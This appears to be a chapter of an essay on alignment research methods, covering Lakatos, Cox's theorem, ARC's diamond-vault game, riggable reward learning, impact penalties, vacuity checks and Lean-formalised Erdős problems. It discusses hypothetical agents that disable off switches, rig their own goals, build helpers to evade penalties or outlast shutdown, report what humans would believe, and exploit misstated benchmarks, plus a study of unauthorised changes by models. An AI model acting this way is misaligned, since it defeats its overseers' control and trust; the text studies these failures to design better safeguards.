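| The tower's guard has no principle behind it | The agent believes set theory is inconsistent and may never press a button |
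| The chicken rule is unsatisfactory | The agent refuses a safe bridge, even when almost nothing is at stake |
| Nobody knows what κ means | No wrong action |
| Hilbert's proof gives no list | None in the theorem |

We can't treat three out of five as a success rate, because people retell the objections that proved right and forget the rest. An objection should also get credit only if it pointed to the flaw that was found, since where most proposals are flawed, any critic will eventually be right about something. Benson-Tilsen does fairly well by this standard. He had warned that the chicken rule wouldn't carry over easily to agents that use probabilities, and those are the agents whose refusal to cross the bridge is hardest to defend.

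The test also needs a time limit, because otherwise an objector can keep saying that the flaw will be found later. One way to set the limit is to give the objection less weight each time a serious search finds nothing. Suppose that, given the objection, the chance of a flaw is 50%, and that a serious search would find an existing flaw half the time. After one fruitless search the chance falls to 33%, and after a second, independent one to 20%. A 20% chance of a flaw is no reason to keep a proposal out of a journal, but it is far too high for an off switch that people may need.

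## Turning an objection into a written requirement

Anyone can check a specific case, so a critic who points to one doesn't need a good track record. Researchers then have to decide what to change, and some changes get rid of the case without explaining it. *Proofs and Refutations (I)*, by the philosopher Imre Lakatos (1963), compares the options using a theorem about solid shapes that nineteenth-century mathematicians repeatedly proved and refuted.

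### A theorem about polyhedra

A *polyhedron* is a solid with flat faces, such as a cube or a pyramid. In 1750 Leonhard Euler noticed that if it has V corners, E edges and F faces, then V − E + F = 2. A cube gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. Augustin-Louis Cauchy's proof of 1811 goes roughly like this:

1. Imagine that the surface is thin rubber. Cut out one face and stretch the rest flat. The total V − E + F drops by one, so the cube now has 8 − 12 + 5 = 1.
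2. Draw diagonals until every face is a triangle. Each diagonal adds one edge and one face, so the total stays the same. The cube needs five diagonals, which gives 8 − 17 + 10 = 1.
3. Remove the triangles one by one from the outside. Each removal takes away either a face and an edge, or a face, two edges and a corner, so the total still doesn't change. The last triangle has 3 − 3 + 1 = 1, so the polyhedron had 2.

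About a year later Simon Lhuilier published a counterexample. Clear crystals with other crystals inside them, in a friend's mineral collection, led him to consider a cube with a cubical hollow. This shape has twice as many corners, edges and faces as a solid cube, so it gives 16 − 24 + 12 = 4.

Lakatos sets the debate in an imaginary classroom, where the pupils defend positions that real mathematicians held. One pupil replies that the hollow cube isn't a polyhedron, because he now defines a polyhedron as a single surface and the hollow cube has two. A classmate glues two triangular pyramids along one edge, which makes a single surface with V − E + F = 6 − 11 + 8 = 3. The first pupil then adds the requirement that exactly two faces meet at each edge. Lakatos calls this way of excluding counterexamples *monster-barring*. The exasperated classmate suggests defining a polyhedron as anything for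 which V − E + F = 2, which would settle the dispute but leave nothing to investigate.

*Exception-barring* accepts the counterexample and restricts the theorem, first to polyhedra without cavities, then to those without cavities or tunnels (a picture frame gives 0), and so on. Nobody can be sure that the list of exceptions is complete. A more cautious pupil restricts it to convex polyhedra, which have no dents or holes. But this excludes polyhedra that fit the theorem, such as a cube whose whole top face is replaced by a pyramid-shaped dent, which gives 9 − 16 + 9 = 2. The restriction also doesn't explain what went wrong with the hollow cube.

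Lakatos prefers *lemma-incorporation*, in which we go back to the proof and find the step that fails. For the hollow cube it is the first step. If we cut a face out of the outer cube, the inner cube is still whole, so the surface won't stretch flat. Cauchy had assumed that every polyhedron can be stretched flat in this way, and lemma-incorporation makes this assumption an explicit condition of the theorem. The condition also excludes the picture frame and the glued pyramids without our having to list them, and it keeps the dented cube. The other two methods can't be relied on to find the hidden assumption because they don't involve examining the proof.

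A small cube sitting on a larger one is still a counterexample to the theorem. It gives 16 − 24 + 11 = 3, although it can be stretched flat. The proof now fails at the second step because the top of the large cube is a ring around the small one, and a single cut across a ring doesn't divide it in two. So the theorem needs the further condition that any diagonal drawn on a face divides it.

One pupil then produces a cylinder, which has three faces, two circular edges and no corners, giving 0 − 2 + 3 = 1. A circle has no diagonals, so the claim that all its diagonals divide it is trivially true. The logical "if" caused the same trouble for the agent that chose five dollars over ten. Another pupil responds by requiring every face to have at least one diagonal. Read literally, that excludes all pyramids, because triangles have no diagonals. A better version requires every face to be a triangle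 or to be divisible into triangles by diagonals.

One pupil shows how arbitrary such repairs can be by pointing out that requiring all polyhedra to have at least 17 edges would exclude the cylinder too. It would also exclude the cube, which has 12. To guard against this, he accepts only conditions that come from the proof.

Lakatos admits that the methods overlap. A mathematician who starts with convex polyhedra and then checks whether the proof uses convexity will reach the same theorem.

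A list of requirements rests on an argument, usually unwritten, that any design meeting them will be good. If researchers reject a design that meets them all, that design is a counterexample to the argument. They can declare that it isn't a real agent, restrict their claim to easier settings, or look for the step of the argument that failed. For CliqueBot, that step was the assumption that two cooperative players would submit identical text, and the requirement that replaced it led to FairBot.

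### Carnap's criteria

Once researchers know which step failed, they still have to decide how to word the new condition. In *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), the philosopher Rudolf Carnap gave four criteria for replacing a vague concept with an exact one, a process he called *explication*. The new concept should be similar enough to the old one to replace it in most uses. It should have exact rules and be fruitful, meaning useful for stating general laws or theorems. It should also be as simple as the other three criteria allow.

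Carnap's example was the word "fish", which used to cover whales. Zoologists replaced it with a narrower concept because far more generalizations hold for cold-blooded animals with gills than for everything that lives in the sea.

"At least 17 edges" is exact and simple, but it has nothing to do with what people mean by a polyhedron and leads to no further theorems. A mistranslated requirement fails on similarity, however exact it is. But the whale example shows that a formula may depart from ordinary usage if it gains enough in return, so a critic who finds a mismatch must also show that the mismatch matters.

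### Halpern's twelve outcomes

Carnap wanted an exact replacement for the idea that evidence supports a hypothesis to some degree. He proposed a particular function but didn't claim that it was the only adequate one (Van Horn, 2017, *From Propositional Logic to Plausible Reasoning*). The physicist Richard Cox had been more ambitious in 1946. He wanted to prove that any sensible way of measuring belief with numbers is equivalent to ordinary probability.

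Let Bel(A | B) be the strength of belief in A, given B. Cox had two main requirements. Belief in "not A" must depend only on belief in A. And belief in "A and B" must depend only on belief in B and belief in A given B, so that for some function F,

Bel(A and B | C) = F(Bel(A | B and C), Bel(B | C)).

For ordinary probability, F is multiplication. Cox also assumed that these functions are smooth. He concluded that we can turn any such measure into a probability by rescaling its numbers, much as we convert Fahrenheit to Celsius.

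The computer scientist Joseph Halpern (1999), in *A Counterexample to Theorems of Cox and Fine*, constructed a measure that has these properties but that no rescaling turns into a probability. It needs only 12 possible outcomes, in four groups of three. Each outcome has a weight, and belief is a share of the weight, as with probability. The one difference is that when the evidence leaves all of group 4 possible, a tiny amount δ of weight moves from that group's first outcome to its second.

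| Group | Weights | First outcome, given the first two | First two, given all three | First outcome, given all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 2, 6 | 3/5 | 5/11 | 3/11 |
| 2 | 5, 6, 8 | 5/11 | 11/19 | 5/19 |
| 3 | 3, 8, 8 | 3/11 | 11/19 | 3/19 |
| 4 | 3, 2, 14 | 3/5 | 5/19 | (3 − δ)/19 |

(Halpern multiplies the weights of the later groups by large powers of ten, which doesn't affect these fractions.)

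In each row, F combines the two middle columns into the last one. If Bel were a rescaled probability, F would be rescaled multiplication, so when combining three numbers, it wouldn't matter whether we started with the first two or the last two. We can test this with 3/5, 5/11 and 11/19. Combining the first two gives 3/11 (group 1), and combining that with 11/19 gives 3/19 (group 3). Starting with the last two gives 5/19 (group 2), and combining 3/5 with that gives (3 − δ)/19 (group 4). The results differ, so Bel can't be a rescaled probability.

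Cox's argument that the order doesn't matter applies only to three beliefs that occur together in a chain of events, each contained in the one before. Here, the numbers 3/5, 5/11 and 11/19 never occur together in such a chain.

### Is the density premise reasonable?

The mathematician Jeff Paris had given a correct proof in 1994 with an extra premise, called *density*. It requires that, for any three numbers between 0 and 1, some chain of events has beliefs as close to those numbers as we like. This excludes Halpern's example and every other case with finitely many outcomes. Terenin and Draper (2015) point out in *Cox's Theorem and the Jaynesian Interpretation of Probability* that the theorem then doesn't apply to a roll of two dice. *The universal logic of repeated experiments* (2026) notes that it doesn't apply to a single coin toss either.

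Paris made the hidden premise explicit, as Lakatos recommends, but it still needed a defence. Halpern, in *Cox's Theorem Revisited*, doesn't find it natural, because many problems in AI have finitely many outcomes. One defence is to add an endless series of coin tosses to every problem, which supplies the missing chains but forces people to hold beliefs about tosses irrelevant to their question. Another is to require a single scale of belief for all problems, so that the chains can come from different problems. Halpern thinks this may be the most reasonable option, though it still rules out a scale with a fixed number of grades, such as "unlikely", "even" and "likely". Terenin and Draper replace density with the requirement that a system able to reason about an event must also be able to reason about repetitions of it.

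*The Inference Framework* (2022) replies to Halpern that a finite set of outcomes doesn't force the scale of belief to have gaps. That is true, but the theorem still fails. Halpern's F is already smooth on the whole range from 0 to 1. The beliefs that actually occur use only a few points in that range, and Cox's two requirements don't constrain F anywhere else.

Halpern later acknowledged that Cox had explicitly assumed that order doesn't matter anywhere on the scale, even at values that no belief takes. That assumption rules out the counterexample. But together with smoothness, it already implies that F is multiplication after a change of scale, which is a large part of what Cox set out to prove.

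Van Horn avoids density. He starts from four requirements, one of which is that irrelevant information must not change how plausible a statement is. He proves that the plausibility of A given X is the share of the logically possible cases allowed by X in which A is also true. His theorem uses one language with infinitely many basic statements for every problem, so it too goes beyond any single finite problem. If X contains only the fact that a coin landed heads on its first 99 tosses, half of the cases X allows have heads on the hundredth, so the plausibility of heads is still one half. Anyone who wants to learn from the first 99 tosses has to include a connection between tosses in X. Carnap had already considered and rejected this function.

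Density is therefore a fair premise in a general theory of reasoning, which must apply to any problem, but it is unrealistic if the goal is only to justify using probability in one finite problem. Halpern didn't suggest giving up probability, which has many other justifications.

### Builders and breakers

In alignment there is often no proof to analyze, so researchers have to find counterexamples another way. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, does this with a game described in its 2021 report *Eliciting latent knowledge*. A "builder" proposes a way to train an AI system, and a "breaker" looks for a case where the method works badly.

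The report's main example is a vault that holds a diamond. An AI system operates the vault's machinery and predicts what the camera will show after any sequence of the machinery's actions. A thief might steal the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the lens, in which case the predicted video would look fine even though the system may have worked out that the diamond will be gone. ARC wants to train a second component, the *reporter*, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" from what the system has worked out.

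The builder first proposes training the reporter on cases where people can tell the right answer, and hoping it stays honest in the others. The breaker describes a reporter that predicts what a person watching the video would believe and gives that as its answer. The person is right in every training case, so this reporter scores the same as an honest one. But when the thief uses the picture, this reporter answers that the diamond is safe. More training cases of the same kind can't distinguish the two reporters.

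An objection counts only if the breaker describes a specific situation and a specific bad result that the training could produce. A general distrust of neural networks isn't enough. The breaker has to show that the bad result is plausible and that nothing in the proposal prevents it, but not that it is likely. The builder then has to change the proposal or find a flaw in the breaker's story.

ARC later invited the public to play builder. It judged 30 proposals from 25 people and awarded $70,000 for proposals from 8 of them. It also published further approaches, with one or two counterexamples that it thought would break each one.

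The low bar for objections makes sense while proposals exist only on paper, because researchers lose little by wrongly rejecting an idea they can return to later. It would be a poor way to choose between finished systems, since it could reject one for a failure that never happens. The game also works only if the players agree on what counts as a bad result. Everyone agrees that a reporter shouldn't call a stolen diamond safe. A breaker couldn't settle the dispute over the Bomb, because both sides already know what happens and disagree about whether it is a mistake.

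### Two translations of "don't tamper"

Some AI systems learn what to value while they are already acting on it. Such a system might steer its own learning towards a goal that is easy to achieve. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) turns the requirement that it not do so into two definitions.

Let h be a complete history of the agent's actions and observations, and P(R | h) the probability that the learning process then gives to reward function R. Let P(μ | h) be the probability that the agent is in environment μ. A learning process is *uninfluenceable* if there is a fixed rule η, which gives the probability of each reward function in each environment, such that for every R and h

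P(R | h) = Σ P(R | η, μ) × P(μ | h), summing over all environments μ.

The right reward is then a fact about the world, and the agent can learn about that reward only by finding out which world it is in.

The other definition concerns averages. Let e(h) = Σ P(R | h) × R be the average reward function after history h. A process is *unriggable* if, from any point g in the agent's life,

Σ P(h | g, π) × e(h), summing over all complete histories h,

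is the same for every policy π. Nothing the agent does can then shift what it expects to learn.

The main example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and accepts the answer as final. Banking is the easier goal, worth 10 points against 1 for medicine. The child's beliefs about the parents determine which definitions the process meets.

| The child's belief | Result of asking the mother | Result of asking the father | Unriggable | Uninfluenceable |
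|---|---|---|---|---|
| They agree, but on which career is a coin toss | Either, 50% each | Either, 50% each | Yes | Yes |
| Each answer is a separate coin toss | Either, 50% each | Either, 50% each | Yes | No |
| The mother will say banker, the father doctor | Banker | Doctor | No | No |

In one world in the middle row, the mother would say banker and the father would say doctor. If the child asks the mother, banker becomes certain, so η must give banker a probability of 1 in that world. But if the child asks the father, η must give doctor a probability of 1 there, and it can't do both.

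Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. Whatever an agent plans to do, its current probability for each environment equals the average of its later probabilities. So if the reward depends only on the environment, its average can't depend on the plan. The converse holds only in a weaker form. If we can enlarge the set of environments, then for any unriggable process there is an uninfluenceable one with the same average rewards, and so the same best behaviour.

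In the middle row, the original four worlds are enough, but the rewards become strange. If both parents would say banker, the reward is 1.5 × banker − 0.5 × doctor. If they would disagree, it is half the banker's reward plus half the doctor's. A child who hears "banker" from the mother averages the rewards in the two worlds where she says it and gets exactly the banker's reward.

The bottom row shows why riggable learning is bad even if you don't mind a little steering. Suppose asking the mother loses the child 1 point under either goal. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 point for a doctor. Yet asking the father would have scored better under either goal. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never makes a sacrifice like this.

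They also trained agents in a small grid world where each step subtracted 0.1 points. In one version, both parents would say "doctor" if asked, and an agent that hadn't asked gave the two careers equal weight. It learned never to ask and went straight for the money, expecting 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9 points. Under the reward for becoming a doctor, it scored −0.1, when it could have scored 0.9.

Their remedy is to refer to something the agent can't affect. If people tell an agent to pursue the goal somebody will write in an envelope in an hour, it can write its own goal there. If they instead tell it to pursue the goal somebody would have written had they never switched it on, the agent gains nothing by writing in the envelope.

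### From a case to a condition

We can use another of their examples to work out a general procedure. Suppose the only requirement on a list is that the learning process be unriggable. An agent is about to play chess, and a fair coin decides both its colour and its goal. On heads it plays white and earns a point if white wins. On tails it plays black and earns a point if white doesn't win. Before the toss, the agent can press a button that swaps the goals but not the colours. Each goal still has a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable. The agent presses the button anyway, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

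1. Build the smallest case that meets the list and that people still reject. This one needs a coin and a button. Taking parts away shows what the objection depends on. If losing were as hard as winning, for example, the agent would have no reason to press.
2. Choose among the four diagnoses: a missing requirement, a mistranslated one, an unrealistic assumption or a mistaken objection. The chess agent plainly tampers with what it is learning to value, and the formula allows it, so the requirement is mistranslated.
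3. Write a condition that excludes the case, and take it from the step that failed. A ban on buttons would be no better than "at least 17 edges". Unriggability fixes the overall odds of each goal, but it lets the agent choose which goal goes with which side of the coin. If the coin lands the same way whatever the agent does, uninfluenceability takes that choice away.
4. Check that accepted solutions survive. The child whose parents agree still passes, and so does an agent told to follow a goal that somebody sealed in an envelope an hour ago.
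5. Check that some design can meet the whole of the longer list. A single example is enough, however ugly. The trick of asking what people would have written makes any learning process uninfluenceable, so the new condition can be met on its own.

Unriggability is harder to meet alongside other requirements. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a process that people can modify while the agent is running "will almost certainly be riggable". Anyone who also wants to correct a running agent therefore has to settle a great deal in advance or accept a weaker condition. The researchers suggest looking for processes that are "almost unriggable" but easier to change. As in the shutdown problem, where requiring safe successors conflicts with the agent's normal goal, somebody has to decide which requirement to relax.

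The new condition also allows a degenerate solution. A child who decides to become a banker regardless of what anyone says has an uninfluenceable learning process, because η can give banker a probability of 1 in every world. The definition requires the right reward to be a fact about the world, but it doesn't specify which fact. In a second round of the procedure, this child would be the starting example, and the missing requirement would be that the agent's goal depend on what its parents actually want.

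## Testing a written requirement

The move from unriggable to uninfluenceable learning started with a case that people already rejected. Researchers can also look for such cases before anyone objects. Alignment researchers have often done this with robots that are supposed to leave vases alone.

### Penalties for side effects

Suppose a robot has to cross a room with a vase in the middle. Its goal doesn't mention the vase, so it takes the shortest path and knocks the vase over. Designers can't list everything a robot should leave alone, so some researchers want to add a general penalty for *impact*, meaning how much the robot changes the world. With a good enough penalty, even a robot with the wrong goal would do little damage.

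In 2018 Alex Turner, who later questioned Holtman's abstract, published 16 desiderata for impact measures and wrote that no existing measure met them. Some are fairly concrete. For example, the penalty should be larger for changes that are hard to reverse and should include the impact of any successor the agent builds. Others are closer to a feeling, such as that the measure should click and that its design shouldn't look like a hack. It helps to warn people that critics will apply these less concrete standards, but nobody can prove that a formula meets them.

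Turner soon had doubts about the list. In a comment on Barnett's *Understanding Recent Impact Measures* (2019), he wrote that the list should no longer be the "guiding star" and that three desiderata from Rohin Shah were about right. Shah's desiderata are that the measure doesn't depend on human values, prevents every catastrophe and leaves the AI system useful. He thinks it is hard to satisfy all three at once.

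By then Turner had a formula to test. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, penalise an agent for changing what it would be able to achieve, a method they call *attainable utility preservation*. The designers give the agent some auxiliary goals besides its real one. Let Q_i(s, a) be the reward the agent could still collect for auxiliary goal i if it took action a in situation s and then did its best at that goal. Let ∅ be the action of doing nothing. The penalty is

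Penalty(s, a) = Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|, summing over all auxiliary goals i,

and the agent's reward R(s, a) becomes

R(s, a) − λ × Penalty(s, a) / Σ Q_i(s, ∅),

where a larger λ makes the agent more cautious.

Suppose the robot has two auxiliary goals, each worth 10 if it stands still, and one of them depends on the vase. Breaking the vase lowers that goal's value to 4, so the scaled penalty is 6/20 = 0.3. With λ = 0.67, the robot loses about 0.2 points. If the straight path breaks the vase and is worth 1 before the penalty, it is worth about 0.8 after it. The robot therefore takes a detour that is worth 0.9 and changes neither goal's value.

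The auxiliary goals don't have to resemble anything people want. Turner and colleagues generated them at random, and five were enough, because an action that destroys options tends to make many goals harder to achieve.

They tested the method in five small grid worlds, each with a side effect to avoid. In three of them, the agent could irreversibly push a crate into a corner, bump into a person, or disable its own off switch. In another, it earned a reward for saving a vase from falling off a conveyor belt and could then put the vase back on the belt. In the last, it could block a pallet that had nothing to do with its task. The table also includes *relative reachability*, an earlier method that penalises an agent for making situations harder to reach.

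| Version | Crate | Person | Off switch | Vase on belt | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Relative reachability | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Compare with the starting situation | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Compare with never having acted | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Penalise only losses of ability | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
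| Look only one step ahead | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Full method | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |

If any change from the starting situation counts as impact, the agent has a reason to stop the pallet. If the agent instead compares the world with one where it never acted, and the vase breaks in that world, it collects its reward and then puts the vase back to be smashed. A penalty for losses alone doesn't discourage the agent from disabling its off switch, because staying on increases what it can achieve.

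The one-step version fails because the agent could still disable the switch a step later. With a discount factor of 0.996, staying on forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.996) = 250 to an auxiliary goal that rewards being on. Pausing for one step and then disabling the switch is worth 249. The penalty is therefore 1 when it should be 250. The full method compares acting now with doing nothing now, then works out what would follow if the agent stayed idle for several more steps.

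### Fourteen situations and one that was missing

In 2019 Daniel Filan collected 14 test situations for impact measures. He wanted people to ask what behaviour they wanted instead of which principles looked most beautiful. One situation shows a problem with the comparison that saved the vase, which penalises a system for changing what would happen if it did nothing from now on. A system has built a working nuclear power plant but hasn't added the safety features yet. If it does nothing, the plant will leak radiation. Adding the safety features would change that outcome, so the penalty discourages the system from adding them.

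Test cases can also be wrong. In one of Filan's, a machine cooks breakfast for the voter who will decide an election. The voter prefers biscuits to apricots, but each breakfast leads to a different winner. Armstrong and a co-author had argued that the machine should make the biscuits, since many trivial things could swing an election that close. Filan wasn't sure, because he didn't like the idea of a machine that may tip every close call. It is also safer to run a test than to reason about how it would turn out. Filan wrote that all published methods, in their default form, would manipulate a supervisor to avoid a high-impact task. When a reader questioned this, he defended it, then decided that his defence was wrong.

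None of the 14 situations has a machine that builds a helper to keep its own penalty low, though one has a machine that could release world-eating nanobots. Armstrong used this gap in *Appendix*, a blog post from early 2020. His robot is rewarded when a robot stands on a blue button at the end of a long corridor. Alcoves along the corridor give any robot that enters them the power to teleport anywhere. The only auxiliary goal is to stand on a red button, which a robot can reach only by teleporting. The robot starts two moves from an alcove. Moving closer would make the auxiliary goal easier and moving away would make it harder, so a heavy penalty keeps the robot exactly two moves from an alcove. It zigzags down the corridor and never gains the power to teleport, as intended.

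If spare parts are now placed near the starting square, the robot can build a helper without penalty by always staying two moves from an alcove, which keeps the value of the auxiliary goal constant. Once the helper is ready, the robot does nothing from then on. The penalty stays at zero because it compares the robot's action with doing nothing. Meanwhile, the helper walks into the alcove and teleports to the blue button. The robot prefers this plan as long as walking would take at least three turns longer than building.

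Turner replied that this was the main open problem for impact measures. He had already listed counting successors as a requirement, but the formula didn't capture it because it measures only what the original agent could achieve. Armstrong's later analysis also reversed the ranking from the grid worlds. If the comparison is with never having acted, a helper mostly defeats attainable utility preservation but not relative reachability, which had failed two of the five tests.

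Turner fixed much of this in 2020. He replaced the auxiliary goals with the agent's own goal, so that any gain in the agent's ability to achieve that goal would count towards the penalty. He also stopped counting immediate reward, so that the agent could do its job, and penalised only gains in ability. The one-step version of the old formula had let the agent disable its off switch at any λ up to 1, while the new formula let it do so only up to 0.125.

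The repairs did not close the helper loophole. If the agent needs ten turns to build a helper, it can program the helper to hold the agent back for a turn if construction finishes on time, and to start work at once if construction finishes a turn late. Building and pausing then lead to the same expected result at every point, so the penalty for building is zero. Armstrong traced the problem to the agent's power to restrict its own future actions, which changes what the formula measures. Turner basically agreed, and took the fact that the loophole remained as some, but not strong, evidence that it was harder to fix than the others.

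Researchers still build on the idea. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) allows any scoring function in place of the Q values and adjusts λ while the agent runs, which gives a formal guarantee about how often violations occur. The guarantee can't cover harm the scores miss.

Another approach is to write down what the agent may change in each task, instead of using a general measure. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) did this for 201 office tasks and tested 11 leading models. The models made changes the user hadn't authorised in 15.2% of all runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the goal. Some of these changes came from ambiguous instructions, but the rate was still 8.4% on tasks with a trap and no ambiguity. These tests find real faults in current systems, but they detect only changes that someone thought to mark as off limits.

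### Requests that never come

A chip designer may require that every request eventually be granted. A chip that never receives a request meets this requirement because there is no request it fails to grant. Engineers say such a chip passes *vacuously*.

Ilan Beer and colleagues at IBM's research laboratory in Haifa reported in 1997 that typically 20% of specifications passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design. They found that a vacuous pass always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the model of the chip's surroundings. The word "always" was probably too strong, because Ben-David, Copty and colleagues note in *Vacuity in practice* that engineers in other studies didn't consider every vacuous pass a problem. A rule for what to do after a power cut passes vacuously in a simulation without power cuts, and that may be fine.

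Beer and colleagues detect vacuity by changing the requirement. If the chip still passes no matter what replaces some part of the requirement, that part doesn't affect the result. Orna Kupferman and Moshe Vardi turned this into a general method. A tool usually needs to try only the replacement that makes the requirement hardest to meet. In this example, we replace "granted" with an impossible event, which must then follow every request. A chip that still passes never gets a request. For the logic that engineers commonly use, this check is no harder in principle than the original verification.

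*A Framework for Inherent Vacuity* applies the idea to the specification itself, before there is a system to test. Alignment researchers are usually in this situation. The child who becomes a banker whatever anyone says has an uninfluenceable learning process. It stays uninfluenceable if we replace the parents' answers with random noise, so the parents play no role. Similarly, a reward of zero explains the observed behaviour, but it would also explain any other behaviour we put in its place.

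A vacuity check can find a part of a requirement that has no effect, but it can't find a part that is missing. For example, a chip can satisfy "every request is granted" non-vacuously while also issuing grants when nobody has asked.

### Controllers that break their own assumptions

Engineers can also have a program build a controller directly from a specification, usually of the form "if the assumptions hold, the guarantees hold". The controller can satisfy such a specification by making an assumption false. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues, 2014) compares this to a football coach who promises to win if none of his players gets injured, and who can keep his promise by injuring one of them in the last few minutes.

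Their formal example, again about requests, assumes that requests keep coming forever and that nobody repeats a request before it has been granted. If both assumptions hold, the controller must grant each request at the next step. A controller that never grants anything meets this specification, because nobody is allowed to ask again after the first request, so requests can't keep coming and the assumptions fail.

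One popular method for building controllers excludes any controller that breaks its guarantee before an assumption has been broken. This rule excludes the silent controller when requests must be granted "at the next step". If we change that to "eventually", the rule no longer excludes it, because it might still grant the request later and so has never definitely broken its guarantee.

A vacuity check replaces the guarantee with something impossible and tests whether the controller still passes. The silent controller does, so the check catches it. The check wouldn't catch a coach who wins honestly when he can and injures a player only when he is losing. Some of his matches end with a win and no injuries, and in those matches, replacing "win" with something impossible would make him break his promise.

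*Cooperative Reactive Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and Könighofer, 2015) has a requirement that catches both. At every point, there must still be a possible future in which the assumptions and the guarantees both hold. The coach violates this as soon as he injures someone. Sometimes no controller can satisfy every desired property of this kind, so the paper ranks combinations of them. Seven properties give 2⁷ = 128 combinations, of which only 15 are different, and the algorithm builds a controller at the highest level it can reach. In the worst case this takes about as long as the standard method, which is already extremely slow.

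The 2014 paper describes a related problem with lazy controllers. Suppose an air traffic system must work as long as fewer than 100 planes arrive at once. If 100 or more arrive, the assumption fails and the system may stop serving any of them. It would still meet its specification, but the people on board would prefer that it keep serving every plane, a bit more slowly.

Carey's robot that avoids the place where its shutdown command works acts like the coach. Carey's sign error resembles the surplus planes, because the off-switch theorem does not apply once the robot's beliefs about people are wrong.

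### What a proof assistant checks

A proof assistant such as Lean can't check whether the theorem it has verified is the one people wanted. Mathematicians have learned this several times from Paul Erdős's problems, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom collects on a website. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom chose their benchmark problems from 652 that were still open in August 2026.

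In November 2025, Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, proved Erdős problem 124 in Lean. In the Zulip Chat Archive's *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (2025), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard rightly asked for someone who knew the problem to confirm the statement "before everyone goes crazy". In a simple case of the problem, the question is whether every sufficiently large number is a sum of powers of 3, 4 and 7, with each power used at most once. These bases qualify because 1/(3 − 1) + 1/(4 − 1) + 1/(7 − 1) = 1.

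As stated, the problem allowed the power zero, so each base contributes a 1, which makes the proof short. In order, the powers are 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16 and so on. For any number x on the list, the smaller powers of 3 add up to at least (x − 1)/2, those of 4 to at least (x − 1)/3, and those of 7 to at least (x − 1)/6. Together they add up to at least x − 1, so there is never a gap before x and we can make every number. Without the 1s, we can't make 1, 2, 5 or 6, and it is much harder to show that the gaps ever stop.

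Erdős and three co-authors posed a harder version of the problem in 1996, and Erdős posed the easier one in later papers. Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who said that Erdős had left out "a key hypothesis" and that without it the problem followed from a known result. Nobody had noticed this until Aristotle solved the problem within hours.

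The statement of Erdős Problem 728 was vague. It asks whether a!b! can divide n!(a + b − n)! when a + b exceeds n by a multiple of log n. If a = n, both expressions equal n!b!, so a wording that only requires a and b to be large has a trivial answer. An AI system proved one reading of the website's statement, but people doubted that Erdős meant that reading. The version that resolved the problem keeps a and b well below n and allows any constants in the size of the gap a + b − n. Sothanaphan (2026), in *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728*, describes the problem as the first Erdős problem "regarded as fully resolved autonomously by an AI system". The system combined GPT-5.2 Pro with Aristotle.

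With problem 978, attempts to write the statement in Lean were enough to expose the fault. The problem concerns a polynomial f of degree k that can't be factorised, and asks whether infinitely many values f(n) are free of (k − 2)th powers, meaning that no prime raised to that power divides them. Take

f(n) = n(n + 1)(n + 2)(n + 3)(n + 4) + 8.

Here k is 5, so the question is about cubes. The product of five consecutive integers is always divisible by 8, so every value of f is divisible by 8, which is 2³, and none is cube-free. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a paper on a collection of open problems written in Lean, reports that the informal problem now has extra conditions, one of which excludes polynomials like this.

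*Formal Conjectures* sorts such errors by where they arise. In a *translation* error, the original sentence is accurate and explicit, but the formal statement departs from it. In an *underspecified* case, the sentence is accurate but lacks detail. In a *source* error, the sentence isn't what its author intended. Translation errors correspond to mistranslated requirements, but an omitted hypothesis, as in problem 124, is closer to a missing requirement.

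Translation errors also affect benchmarks. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) describes formal versions of competition problems that were easier than the originals, for example because they covered only non-negative numbers. An AI system that proved the easier version still got full credit.

A footnote in *LeanMarathon* (2026) reports that graders found only 13 of 200 AI solutions to Erdős problems (6.5%) "meaningfully correct". Some of the other 187 failed because of plain mistakes, so they can't all be counted as misread problems.

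One precaution is to have a person write the statement that the AI system must prove. Feedbagel's *AI-Assisted Mathematical Problem Solving* describes how Boris Alexeev used Aristotle to formalise a proof for problem 367 but wrote the final statement by hand to guard against exploits by the AI. The process took two or three hours.

Publishing a result with its exact limits also helps. Suppose a machine-checked proof shows that a program can't crash with a memory error if it runs on a single thread and its input is below a set size. If the announcement includes both conditions, readers can see that the proof doesn't cover larger inputs or multiple threads, which they couldn't tell from "The program is secure."

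### Checks for alignment proposals

Changing one part of a theorem and seeing whether it still holds takes less work than the other checks, because it needs no working system. Someone who had replaced AIXI in Hutter's 2002 theorem with an agent that always presses the same key might have noticed years earlier that every policy is Pareto optimal.

Designers can test a safety theorem by asking which of its premises the agent could make false, and what it would gain by doing so. In the off-switch game, for example, a robot that could confuse the human badly enough would lose its reason to leave the switch alone. The game has no action for confusing the human, so designers would have to add one and solve the game again.

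Researchers can also reuse existing test cases. They could run a new shutdown design in Holtman's car factory, including the version where people attack it, then with Carey's sign error, and then with a pile of spare parts within reach. This would take some programming, because the cases come from different models. A design that fails such simple tests needs more work, though passing them wouldn't prove much about a machine far more capable than its makers.

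Lean is useful once a proposal has a theorem, and Duclaux and colleagues have already used it for programs that read each other's code. Someone who didn't write the proof should write or at least check the definitions, as Alexeev did. A good way to check them is to look for the worst agent they allow. A definition of "accepts shutdown", for example, might allow an agent that stops when told to but leaves a helper running.
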